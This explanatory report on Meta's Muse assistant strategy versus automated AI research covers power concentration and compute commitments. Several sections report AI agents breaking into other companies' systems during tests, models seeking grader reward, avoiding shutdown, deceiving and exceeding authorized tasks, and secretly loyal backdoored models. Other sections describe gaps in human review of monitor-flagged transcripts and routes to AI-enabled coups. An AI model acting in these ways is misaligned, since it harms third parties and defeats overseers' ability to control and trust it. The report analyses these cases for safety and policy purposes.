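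Anthropic found no sign that Claude had hidden its actions or pursued goals beyond the exercise. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The drop suggests that people can still reduce a fault from one generation to the next, but 30% is a bad result for a model that works with little supervision.

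Google's Gemini also got into three companies' systems during tests, according to *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (The Indian Express, September 2026).

### Meta's incident

Meta confirmed its own incident in early August, within a day of launching its coding agent, Muse Code. A Muse Spark model had exploited a security flaw in another company's systems. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, an outside testing company. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Meta was still investigating and promised a full retrospective.

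Irregular was also the testing partner in Anthropic's first three incidents, so these cases are weaker evidence of each developer's carelessness than if each company had made a separate mistake. OpenAI's case was different because its agent found and exploited an unknown flaw to reach the internet, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026).

Meta's incident shows that developers following the assistant strategy can have these problems too. A personal agent has to write programs, use unfamiliar services and work around obstacles, and the same skills help a model break into a company. A model can do damage without being the best hacker. Meta had reported in April 2026 that the first Muse Spark was well behind its rivals at hacking, but Anthropic's models got in through basic weaknesses such as poor passwords.

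However, the incident provides little evidence about research automation at Meta, because the model was taking a hacking test rather than helping to build a successor. The same is true of the incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI. They show that models sometimes do harmful things to complete a task and that developers can fail to contain them, but not that faults accumulate from one generation of models to the next.

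### Learning to please the grader

The OpenAI agents that kept attacking Hugging Face were trying to satisfy a grader. A *reward-seeking* model aims for a high score instead of trying to do the task well. This is hard to detect because a good grader usually gives high scores to the work a user wants.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), by Højmark and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes a way to tell whether a model is trying to please its grader or its users or developers. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which included no safety training, and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. For instance, if a model believes that its grader likes long reports and its users like short ones, the length of its reports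 shows whom it is trying to please.

Later versions of o3 sided more with the grader, which suggests that reinforcement learning can itself produce reward-seeking, even if nobody intends it. Developers normally add safety training, and o3 is now an old model, so the experiment doesn't show how common reward-seeking is in current products.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, December 2026) suggests why this happens. Its mathematical framework for how traits spread during reinforcement learning predicts that, with the same amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking.

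As a simplified example, suppose a developer runs 1,000 practice attempts, split evenly among different kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind can earn a reward at most 100 times if there are 10 kinds, and at most 10 times if there are 100. A habit of working out what the grader rewards can earn a reward in all 1,000 attempts either way. That is 10 times as many rewards as the narrow trick can earn with 10 kinds of task, and 100 times as many with 100 kinds.

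Honest effort also works on every kind of task, so varied training should favor it too. But if the grader mistakenly accepts a faked result, a reward-seeking model gets the points and an honest one may not. The grader's accuracy therefore matters at least as much as the variety of the tasks.

Both strategies face this problem, because personal agents also need varied training. A reward-seeking personal agent might flatter its user, but a reward-seeking research agent may be building the grader for the next model, and its mistakes could then shape what that model learns.

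Reinforcement learning doesn't make every fault worse. Anthropic found some biased reasoning in its training transcripts, but this reasoning did not become more common as training went on, and adding more tasks designed to teach good behavior reduced it. OpenAI is also expanding its use of graders that assess how a model completed a task and reward the model for stopping safely when a task is impossible.

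### How much of the agents' work do people read?

Anthropic's agents produce far more text than its staff can read, so other AI systems monitor it first. According to figures that Pistillo and colleagues collected, these monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, and people review about 50 a week.

If the monitors flag one transcript in a thousand, 100,000 flags imply a total of 100 million transcripts a week. If they flag two in a thousand, the total is 50 million. The share that people review is therefore:

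50 / 100,000,000 = 0.00005%

50 / 50,000,000 = 0.0001%

On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, people read at most about one transcript in a million, and one in 2,000 of those that the monitors flag. OpenAI's reports imply that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its coding agents' sessions reached a human reviewer.

No developer could have people read every transcript. If each took five minutes, reading just 1% of 50 million a week would occupy more than 1,000 people full time. Whether the monitors pick out the right transcripts matters more than the share people read. Monitors have gaps in their coverage, sometimes fail, and may share blind spots with the agents they monitor.

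The human reviewers may also miss things. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of how well reviewers catch problems. They suggest planting flaws in the agents' work and counting how many get past both the monitors and the people. US airport security similarly adds images of fake weapons to the X-rays that screeners check.

People also react slowly compared with agents. In one OpenAI incident, a monitor flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later, but stopping the run took another two and a half hours. If a large incident produced 5,000 flags and people kept reviewing 50 a week, they would need 100 weeks to get through them, though a company would surely add staff in an emergency.

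An AI agent may strongly influence a decision even when a person formally makes it. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which researchers secretly assigned each participant's AI agent an option to favor. Participants chose that option 86% of the time. Some would have chosen it anyway, so the agents probably changed fewer than 86% of the choices. Still, requiring a manager to approve every large training run offers limited protection if she relies on an agent to tell her whether the run is safe.

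### Thresholds, pauses and a shelved model

In a safety framework, a developer describes a dangerous ability in advance and commits to stronger safeguards if its models reach it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, for example, had a threshold for AI that improves itself. A model would reach the critical level if it produced one model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024, and kept up that pace for several months. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its safety rules.

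Anthropic has told investors that it may soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", according to Pistillo and colleagues. It is considering requiring human approval for certain decisions, but has not said which. These thresholds are useful only if a developer measures its own research accurately, and METR already thinks Anthropic may have crossed an early threshold without saying so.

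OpenAI has also paused work on some models. In August 2026, it announced a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning after the Hugging Face incident, and its largest planned run stayed on hold longer. It paused again from September 20 to October 1, this time halting training and testing of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI describes the rules that followed. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the barriers that contain it. A central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Staff must write *safety cases*, which are evidence-backed arguments that a model is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI reviews each model before it moves from research to use by staff, and again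 before release.

Reviewing a model before staff use it is especially important for research automation, because the model can influence its successor as soon as the company's researchers start using it.

On September 28, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorized tasks.

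OpenAI launched Dots the next day, during its second pause, using the older GPT-6 Astra. A developer can therefore slow its research without delaying a new product if it already has a good enough model. The faults in GPT-6.1 Astra would have been serious in a personal agent too, because an agent that exceeds its authority might buy something its user never approved.

OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers did not wait long. But OpenAI gave up a planned release while competing closely with Anthropic for business customers, which suggests that its safety tests sometimes change its decisions.

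### Which of these safeguards does Meta have?

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* sets thresholds for loss of control, cybersecurity, and chemical and biological risks. Meta added the part about loss of control when it updated an earlier framework in 2026. Meta also assesses models before release and publishes the results.

In its April 2026 report, Meta rated the risk that the first Muse Spark would cause a loss of control as "moderate or lower". One test was whether the model could speed up AI development so much that Meta could no longer evaluate it properly. Meta concluded that it could not, because it was too limited at long, creative research. On MLE-bench, which tests machine learning engineering, Muse Spark scored 15.8 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 52.0. Opus may have scored higher partly because it remembered some winning solutions, but Muse Spark also scored lowest of the four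 models Meta compared.

The model's lack of skill was reassuring, but it had a misalignment rate of 47.7% in a test of whether agents act against their developer's wishes, for example to avoid being shut down. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 51.4%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both scored zero. The situations were artificial, and Meta has trained several newer models since. But those models are also much better at long programming tasks, and Muse Wonder beat its rivals on some of them in October, so Meta can no longer rely as heavily on its models being too weak to be dangerous.

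Meta's monitoring of its own agents is harder to judge because Pistillo and colleagues cite figures on human review only from Anthropic and OpenAI. In August, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter that questioned Meta's internal safeguards and called such misconfigurations "unacceptable when the stakes are this high". Meta delayed a product, Muse, for several months to improve its safety, whereas OpenAI's pauses delayed the training of new models. If Meta devotes substantial computing power to self-improvement, as Zuckerberg plans, it will need internal safeguards as much as its rivals do.

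### Is internal use easier to watch and stop?

Research agents are arguably safer than personal ones, because a developer knows which employees use them, owns the computers they run on and can read their work without invading a customer's privacy. It can also switch them all off.

OpenAI's investigation gives this argument some support. The company was not running its monitors on the tests that led to the Hugging Face incident. It says the monitoring system it had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, though by then the company knew what to look for. In a later test, giving a model the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT reduced its likelihood of attacking the infrastructure by a factor of up to 100 or more.

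But these results also show that OpenAI had protected its customers better than its own laboratory. It turned off safeguards that the public version had so that it could measure what its models could do. One team noticed some of the unusual activity in late May, but the people handling security incidents in early July didn't learn that it was significant. OpenAI didn't link its agents to the Hugging Face break-in until July 20, about eight weeks after the team noticed the activity. Anthropic took even longer, discovering its January incident in August.

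Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, told Osmonbekov she was surprised that developers had not been monitoring these tests in real time. Developers could have watched the agents more closely. Customers can't push developers to do this, because they never see the agents at work. OpenAI and Anthropic have since tightened their monitoring, so internal use is probably safer now than it was in July.

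Better monitoring will help most with incidents such as break-ins, which a monitor can recognize and a person can interrupt. Inherited misalignment could be much harder to notice. If model A has already taught model B to fake results, switching off A within 35 seconds won't fix B.

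## Which strategy concentrates capability more?

The automation strategy probably limits the strongest models to fewer organizations, because a developer gains most from an AI researcher that its rivals don't have. The assistant strategy is more likely to give a few companies influence over the daily choices of a billion people. Automation becomes the bigger concern if AI greatly speeds up its own development, and experts disagree about whether it will.

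### What can end up in few hands

A few companies could have the strongest models, the computing power, the users and their data, or the power to decide what AI systems do. Having one of these doesn't always mean having the others. A university that downloads an open-weight model can use it however it likes, but may be able to run only ten copies while a large developer runs a million. A family with a free personal agent may use a better model than the university, but the agent's developer owns the chips, stores the family's history and can change the agent's rules.

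| What few may hold | Assistant strategy | Automation strategy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The strongest models | Many people use a good model, though rarely the best | Staff and selected customers can use a better model for months |
| Computing power | A few companies own the chips that serve everyone | A few companies own the chips and use more of them for their own research |
| Users and data | A few services learn about a billion people's lives | Developers see the code and documents of fewer, larger customers |
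| Decisions | Users choose the tasks, while the developer sets rules and defaults | A few managers choose the goals, and AI systems make more of the smaller decisions |

### Zuckerberg's case for a balance of power

In his August 2026 essay for Meta, Zuckerberg argues that wide access to AI is the foundation of safety. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People want different things, so no single superintelligence could be good to everyone.
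2. People, companies and governments keep one another in check as long as none is far stronger than the rest.
3. Superintelligence makes its holder much stronger, so anyone who held it alone would escape those checks.
4. If everyone has a superintelligent agent that serves its user's goals, the checks keep working.
5. Developers should therefore distribute superintelligence as widely as possible.

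He illustrates this with lawyers. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when wrong. If everyone had one, he expects trials to be fairer than they are today. Similarly, one person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost any system, but if everyone had one, they would use it to repair their software. Axios' *Zuckerberg* quotes him as "more worried about centralization" than about any of the specific risks others discuss.

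Researchers who worry about automated AI development accept part of this argument. One example is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the policy research organization GovAI and others, co-written by OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. They write that checks on power work only while no actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the others. They therefore disagree with Zuckerberg mainly over step 4, whether an agent for everyone would keep power balanced.

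### Would everyone's agents balance one another?

Two people with the same model don't have equal power if one of them can run it for much longer. Suppose a tenant with Muse's free allowance of 100 million tokens a week faces a large property company in court. If the company spends $100,000 on Meta's cheaper Spark 1.3 at list prices, and nine in ten tokens are input, it gets about 65 billion tokens, or 645 times the tenant's weekly allowance. Extra computation helps less and less once a model has found the best arguments, so a tenant who could never have afforded a lawyer may still gain a lot, though the company would keep an advantage.

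Zuckerberg himself relies on unequal computing power to explain how society would stop criminals. He expects the police and military to have more of it and so get more intelligence from the same models. By the same reasoning, large institutions would have an advantage over individuals.

Universal access also works badly where attack is easier than defense. Chan and colleagues expect that hacking and its countermeasures could both move at the speed of AI. In biology, AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one person at a time. Zuckerberg wants governments to control the physical production of harmful materials and approve new treatments faster. He also says developers should change their strategy if harmful examples appear, but that would be too late for the victims of the first engineered pandemic.

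Another objection is that people can have access to a company's agent without controlling it. A billion copies of Muse would share one model and one company's rules, so they would share many of the same faults. Users could hardly rely on them to check Meta. Zuckerberg does say that the balance would be stronger if several leading developers had models with different values. Several competing suppliers would probably restrain Meta more than another hundred million Muse accounts would.

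### Does the argument pass over loss of control?

Platformer argues that Zuckerberg recasts AI safety as a question of who has power, when the more basic question is whether people can control the systems at all. The column compares his plan to giving everyone a dragon in the name of safety. It also notes that more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had called on the US government to create a way to slow AI development. One of them was Dawn Song, Meta's vice-president of AI research and another co-author of Chan and colleagues' paper.

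Platformer also finds that Zuckerberg's policy proposals closely match Meta's commercial interests. For example, he wants to protect distillation, which would let Meta train its models on the outputs of its rivals' models. That is a good reason to be suspicious of the proposals, but distillation also spreads capability.

Zuckerberg's essay does discuss loss of control, though briefly. His solution is to reserve most computing power for people's own goals, but his example of a self-improving system that becomes 100 times as efficient shows how fragile this would be. If such a system has a share f of the world's computing power, it matches everyone else combined when:

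100 × f = 1 − f, so f = 1/101, or about 1%

With 10% of the computing power, the system would have about 11 times as much effective intelligence as everyone else combined. Reserving 90% for people would preserve the balance only if their agents quickly received the same improvements and people could control those agents. Zuckerberg's plan therefore depends at least as much on how fast discoveries spread as on who gets the chips.

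He also suggests that several labs might develop self-improving AI at around the same time and check one another. But he doubts that people can count on such systems to be benevolent without human direction.

### Open weights, privacy and Meta's board

Zuckerberg's critics say that Meta would control everyone's agents, and open weights are part of his answer. In October 2026, Meta released an 816-billion-parameter model that anyone can download (*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, Meta, 2026). Meta kept its more advanced Muse Wonder closed, and Alexandr Wang gave security and performance as the reasons, according to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026).

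Meta advertises that Muse Spark Open can run on Apple's M5 Ultra Mac Studio, a desktop computer. Even at half a byte per parameter, a common way to save memory, the model takes up about 408 gigabytes, roughly 25 times the memory of a 16-gigabyte laptop. Zuckerberg said when he launched Muse in September that he didn't think billions of people would buy a Mac Studio and set it up at home, according to Sources' *Mark Zuckerberg on Muse, Meta's biggest AI bet yet*. The open model will therefore mostly help universities, governments and companies that rent out computing power. They can use it to offer people an alternative to Meta's agent, and Meta can't take the model back.

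Zuckerberg has never promised to make everything open source. In the same interview, he said "It's not that everything we do is open source either", according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*. According to the article, the wide distribution he champions comes through a Meta product, not downloadable weights.

Zuckerberg's answer to privacy concerns is a planned confidential version of Muse. He and Nat Friedman recruited Moxie Marlinspike, the founder of the encrypted messaging service Signal, to build it. When *Meta's new motto* (Fried, 2026) examined Meta's practices in late September, the confidential version was not yet available, and some of Muse's other privacy protections did not apply to Meta AI in Facebook and Instagram.

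If the confidential version works, Meta will know less about its users, but it will still choose the model, the default settings and the size of the free allowance.

Zuckerberg also says that nobody, including himself, should decide alone how to deploy superintelligence. He is giving Meta's independent directors the power to approve its safety criteria for releasing models and to review each release. This limits him, though perhaps only weakly, because a founder who controls a company can usually replace its directors. As he describes it, the arrangement covers only releases, so Meta could keep a powerful model internal without the directors reviewing it.

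Konwinski (2026), a co-founder of the software company Databricks, shares the worry that a few private companies will decide who can work at the frontier. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he proposes a research commons with enough resources to compete, rather than unconditional openness. This would help the university that can run only ten copies of an open model, since it needs computing power more than weights.

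### How a small lead could last

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) is about competition between the United States and China, but its reasoning can also apply to companies. A developer with more chips can run more experiments and so find more ways to use its chips efficiently. As its models take over more of the research, they help find further improvements. Anthropic expects the advantage in computing power to grow into a "durable lead in AI itself".

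Suppose company A starts with twice as many chips as company B. A makes its software 10% more efficient every quarter, while B makes its software 5% more efficient. After two years, A's effective computing power is 2.9 times B's, even though neither has bought more chips. But if B copies each of A's improvements one quarter late, A's effective computing power is only 2.2 times B's. Copying therefore removes most of the advantage A gained from research, though A still has twice as many chips.

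Anthropic estimated the American lead over China in May 2026 at several months or more. It thinks the US could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening export controls and stopping Chinese companies from distilling American models. The newsletter ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses Anthropic of unfounded confidence and an unwillingness to consider contrary evidence in its policy papers. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in restricting its rivals' access to chips and to its models. The estimate of 12 to 24 months is therefore more a hope than a reliable prediction.

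Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI does all of the research, a single developer's chips could run AI researchers equivalent to at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands of people such a company employs now. This assumes models that are as good as experts and cost about as much to run as today's. Whether progress then speeds up depends on r, which is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles.

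If r is 1.5, doubling the research makes software about 2.8 times as efficient, so the same chips can run 2.8 times as many AI researchers. The research workforce then grows faster than the difficulty of new discoveries, and progress accelerates. If r is 0.7, software becomes only about 1.6 times as efficient, and progress slows. The paper cites central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. At those values, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation, unless something else held it back.

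These estimates are very uncertain, but they show how a short lead could become a large one. If developer A is three months ahead of developer B and both are progressing ten times as fast as today, A's lead equals 30 months of progress at today's pace. B may still reach A's current position in three months, so the lead in time hasn't grown. To make the lead last, A has to use its advantage before B catches up, for example by earning enough to buy up scarce chips. A government might attack its rivals' computers. Chan and colleagues warn that rivals who fear this might act first.

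### How much progress a release delay hides

Suppose a developer always releases its models three months after its staff start using them. If the pace of research is constant during that time, then:

hidden progress = length of the delay × speed of progress

The table gives progress in months at today's pace. It also shows how much progress a four-month lag represents, because the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in 2026.

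| Speed of research | Three-month release delay | Four-month lag of open models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 3 months | 4 months |
| Twice as fast | 6 months | 8 months |
| Four times as fast | 12 months | 16 months |
| Ten times as fast | 30 months | 40 months |

If METR is right that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before, the company may already be in the second row. A developer moving at four times the normal speed would have to release each model within about three weeks to keep the public no more than three months of ordinary progress behind. That would leave little time for safety tests, so releasing models that quickly would become dangerous.

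Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that if self-improvement makes each release a larger jump, society also loses the chance to learn from the harm that the models in between would have done. For example, a family might go from an agent that sometimes buys the wrong flour to one that can run a company in a single release.

This example supports Zuckerberg's complaint about labs that keep their best models to themselves, but the complaint applies just as much to Meta if Meta uses a self-improving system internally.

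### What could keep rivals close

Limited computing power could prevent the fastest scenarios. Chan and colleagues write that software alone probably can't produce an intelligence explosion if research experiments need to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If small experiments are good enough, the leader can test many more ideas on the same chips, but the evidence on whether they are is mixed. Training runs can also take three months or more, a delay that even a very fast researcher would find hard to avoid.

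But a shortage of chips also makes it harder for companies that are behind to catch up. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that the Chinese company Huawei would produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Compute limits could therefore slow everyone down and still leave a few companies far ahead.

Zuckerberg writes that AI innovations are "copied and absorbed within months", and an October 2026 interview with him and Wang has a segment titled "Why AI won't be winner-take-all". The industry's record so far supports him. But rivals can distill a model only if they can query it, so an assistant used by millions of people is easier to copy than a research model that never leaves the company, although employees may take ideas with them when they change jobs. Pistillo and colleagues argue that the possibility of a permanent lead adds to the pressure on companies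 to automate quickly.

Open models also depend on a small number of developers. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, writes that more than 20 Chinese open models would be better than the best Western one without Meta's Muse Spark Open and Beam, a model from the American company Reflection. These two releases roughly halved the gap between American and Chinese open models. But Meta has kept one generation of its best models closed, and Anthropic reports that Chinese labs seem to be starting to do the same. If Meta and the Chinese labs stopped publishing weights, people would have to rely on much weaker open models within a year or two.

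Chan and colleagues agree that spreading capability could help preserve checks on power. They also warn that badly designed rules could let a government slow research at every company except one it favors. That warning partly supports Zuckerberg's distrust of regulation, though overall they call for more government oversight.

Experts disagree on whether automated research will make progress accelerate or level off. CSET warns that new data may not settle the question, because the two sides make different assumptions about how research works. If acceleration stays modest, copying may keep the leading companies close in capability. The larger concern would then be the power that popular assistants have over their users.

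### How a popular assistant gains power

ChatGPT and Google's Gemini app each have more than a billion users. A personal agent costs much more to run than a chatbot, which favors companies with another source of income. Sources notes that startups such as Instinct and Town don't have a business like Meta's to pay for free use. If a startup served a million families who each used 1% of Muse's launch allowance, it would pay about $81 million a year at Spark's list prices. A startup would need rich investors to keep paying that for as long as Meta can.

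Users may also find it hard to switch assistants. Suppose a parent's agent has learned over two years which child can't eat nuts, which plumber is reliable and when to ask before spending money. Teaching all this to a new agent takes her ten hours. Even if the new agent is clearly better and saves her an extra five minutes a week, she needs 120 weeks to recover that time.

Agents could also make switching easier. Much of their information about a user comes from email and calendars that a rival's agent could read too, and the old agent might write a summary for the new one. Memory will tie people to one company less strongly if developers allow such transfers. A developer that is sure its agent is the best has little reason to block them.

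The agent can also influence what people buy. Wang told the podcast Cheeky Pint that his agent, which runs on Meta's Muse, buys him tea every week from obscure sellers and has found farms in Taiwan and Japan. Agents could therefore help small businesses that few people would find by themselves. But Zuckerberg eventually wants Meta to take a small cut of transactions, perhaps paid by the seller. Meta would then earn more if its agent favored sellers that pay.

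If 100 million households each spent $1,000 a year through one agent, the agent would direct $100 billion of spending a year. Steering 5% of that towards favored sellers would move $5 billion. Each household sees only its own purchases, so it couldn't tell whether the agent had passed over a better offer. No one has shown Muse doing this, but Meta could reduce the risk by charging every seller the same rate and letting outsiders test the agent's choices.

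Influence over opinions is harder to measure. In July 2025, users discovered that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, looked up Musk's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The company said this was unintended. If an assistant with as many users as ChatGPT changed the mind of one user in a thousand, it would change more than a million minds. Newspapers and television have also influenced millions of people, but anyone can see what they publish or broadcast, whereas an assistant talks to each person privately.

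Both strategies give a developer this sort of influence if enough people use its products. The influence is strongest for personal agents, because people rarely ask a coding agent how to vote.

### Could a few people use AI to seize power?

In the past, anyone who wanted to seize a country needed many others to cooperate. Soldiers could refuse to fire, and civil servants could refuse to carry out orders. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of very capable AI, describes three ways advanced AI could remove these obstacles.

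A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the leader. For example, a military might rush to buy robots during a crisis and train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without specifying which comes first. The head of state could later give them an illegal order.

A few people could also keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to design weapons, hack military systems or plan a political takeover. A company that had automated its research would need fewer employees, so fewer people could notice and report the plan.

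The last route is secret loyalty, in which a model hides its purpose. Forethought imagines a chief executive who orders a company's AI researchers to make the next generation of models secretly loyal. These models pass the loyalty to their successors, including some that the military buys. Faults can pass from one model to the next in a similar way, but in this case someone has planned it.

Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, define a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without telling its operators, auditors or users. They report that people can already train simple forms of secret loyalty into open-weight models, and that auditors who see only the models' answers can miss them. They count Grok consulting one person's views as related evidence, though it doesn't show that anyone planned a secret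 loyalty.

A small demonstration is still very far from a coup. Forethought says all three routes need AI well beyond what existed in April 2025, when it published the report. Models have since become much better at programming, but armies still consist mostly of people. Someone would have to build the robots and persuade a military to depend on them. If employees or auditors caught a company planting a secret loyalty, the company could lose its customers and face prosecution.

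In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, Banerjee argues that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than misaligned AIs. An attacker would probably ask an automated AI researcher to do the work, so auditors could search the instructions that people give to AI systems. So few people might benefit that auditors could also test for loyalty to each one. And models from different companies are unlikely to share a secret loyalty, so they can check each other. These defenses fail if the attacker can delete the records or choose the auditors. Forethought therefore wants security measures that bind senior executives too.

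The automation strategy makes such a plot easier because only a few people have access to the strongest models and fewer employees have to cooperate. But a developer with a popular assistant could reach more potential targets, including officials who let the assistant read their email. Wide access helps prevent a plot most when journalists, courts and opposition parties get models good enough to detect it. Forethought recommends sharing advanced capabilities with several independent groups, while Zuckerberg aims to give them to everyone.

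It also recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and prevent any one person from directing enough of it to stage a coup. A country that bought all its military AI from one developer would lose the protection that competing models provide, even if every citizen had that developer's agent on their phone.

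## Would spending more compute on users and less on research make AI safer?

In mid-September 2026, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta had committed most of its computing power to serving people instead of racing to build AI that improves itself. This could make AI safer if it slowed the development of models that people can't yet control. But Meta promised users a share of its computing power and didn't cap the amount it uses for research, so its research can keep growing as long as its data centers do.

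### What did Meta promise?

Zuckerberg (2026) made the announcement in an X post answering Amodei's call for a coordinated slowdown. He described committing the "significant majority of compute towards serving people" as one of the best ways to develop AI safely, and said other labs could do it too. He did not give a percentage, define "serving" or say how outsiders could verify the commitment.

His August essay for Meta has a looser version, in which the company would join other labs and cloud companies in reserving most computing power for people, but would also set aside enough for self-improvement "to remain competitive". The September post neither repeats nor withdraws this condition. If it still applies, Meta has to devote more computing power to self-improvement whenever its rivals do, and can keep its promise to users only by building more data centers.

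Compute clearly serves people when it's used to answer a parent's request for a dinner plan, but not when it's used to run an experiment for Meta's next model. It would be harder to classify compute that Meta used to train a cheaper model for Muse, or to run its coding agent for its own engineers while they developed that model's successor.

How Meta counts advertising could matter most. PPC Land points out that Zuckerberg's essay never mentions advertising, although Meta's $59.36 billion in quarterly ad revenue pays for the computing power. Suppose Meta counted all its chips, and 60% of them ranked posts and chose ads on Facebook and Instagram. If that work counted as serving people, Meta would meet a 60% target even if its AI lab used all the other chips for research and none for Muse.

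### How do other developers divide their compute?

Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on computing for research and training and $2.7 billion on serving customers. Research and training made up about 60% of the combined amount. The estimate relies on press reports of projections from late 2025. Anthropic's revenue has grown so much since then that serving customers may now take the larger share.

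Anthropic protects compute for research much as Meta says it protects compute for users. Its finance chief, Krishna Rao, said there is a level of compute for developing models "that we will not go below", even if that makes it harder to serve customers, according to Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*. A company that is growing quickly could keep both promises.

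Anthropic has also proposed compute allocation as one of three measures the public could use to follow AI development. In the week of July 13–20, 2026, safety work used about 6% of its research and development compute, and AI-driven research used about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). These percentages exclude compute used to serve customers.

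Safety work is research too, as the 6% figure shows. If Anthropic moved half of its research chips to serving customers and cut every project equally, it would halve its safety research. A developer that wants to be safer has to cut the research that makes models more capable while protecting the research that makes them easier to control, but some projects do both.

Outsiders have to estimate how Meta divides its chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes estimates for five developers, including Meta Superintelligence Labs, the part of Meta that develops its models. Epoch counts the computing power a developer uses rather than what it owns, because some developers rent most of theirs. A promise that covered only Meta's own data centers would leave out any research on rented chips.

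### Why a share doesn't limit research

People often compare data centers by how many gigawatts of electrical power they need. Meta's AI infrastructure passed five gigawatts by October 2026. Suppose developer A has five gigawatts and reserves 60% for users, while developer B has 1.5 gigawatts and reserves 20% (these percentages are made up).

| Developer | Total | Share for users | Left for research |
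| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5 GW | 60% | 2 GW |
| B | 1.5 GW | 20% | 1.2 GW |
| A, after doubling its data centers | 10 GW | 60% | 4 GW |
| A, after doubling them and reserving more for users | 10 GW | 80% | 2 GW |

Developer A uses most of its chips to serve people and still does more research than B. To reduce its research to B's 1.2 gigawatts, A would have to reserve 76% of its compute for users. If it then doubled its data centers, it would have to reserve 88% to keep research at the same level.

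Such growth is normal in the industry. Meta plans $145 billion in capital spending on compute for 2026, about twice the previous year's total (Forlini, 2026, *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*). *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts OpenAI's growth at 3x per year and Anthropic's third-quarter spending at nearly $10 billion. If computing power also grew fourfold a year, a developer could halve the share it gives to research and still double the amount of computing power research receives within a year.

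Fixing the share of compute that goes to research may become more restrictive later. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute, and that the largest developers together probably used less than half. So they can still add research chips without taking any from their users. Once they use most of the world's supply, their compute can grow only about as fast as manufacturers produce chips.

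Even a fixed amount of compute produces more research every year as models and training methods become more efficient. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes someone at METR who makes this point and argues that a very large part of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from efficiency. If software became twice as efficient, developer A could do as much with its two gigawatts as it could with four today.

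A developer can also move chips between users and research. Suppose A promises users an average of 60% of its compute over a year. It could give them about 73% for nine months and 20% for the other three, which still averages 60%. It would then have four gigawatts for research for three months, which is enough time for some large training runs. Users would notice slower service but wouldn't know the reason.

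Chips that serve users are also well suited to reinforcement learning, because a model practicing a task does much the same computation as one answering a customer. Serving users can also contribute directly to research. When a programmer uses a coding agent and the tests pass, the agent's developer may get a worked example to train on, even though the computation counts as serving.

Meta's promise could still make AI safer if Meta reserved so much compute for users that its capability research shrank while its safety research continued. Its models would then probably improve more slowly, and Meta would have more time to find their faults. Zuckerberg has published nothing that commits Meta to shrinking its capability research.

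### Limits on speed and capability

Other proposals try to slow development more directly. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, which said that society may need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks (quoted in Reece, 2026). According to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, the letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. It therefore asked for the means to slow down later rather than an immediate pause.

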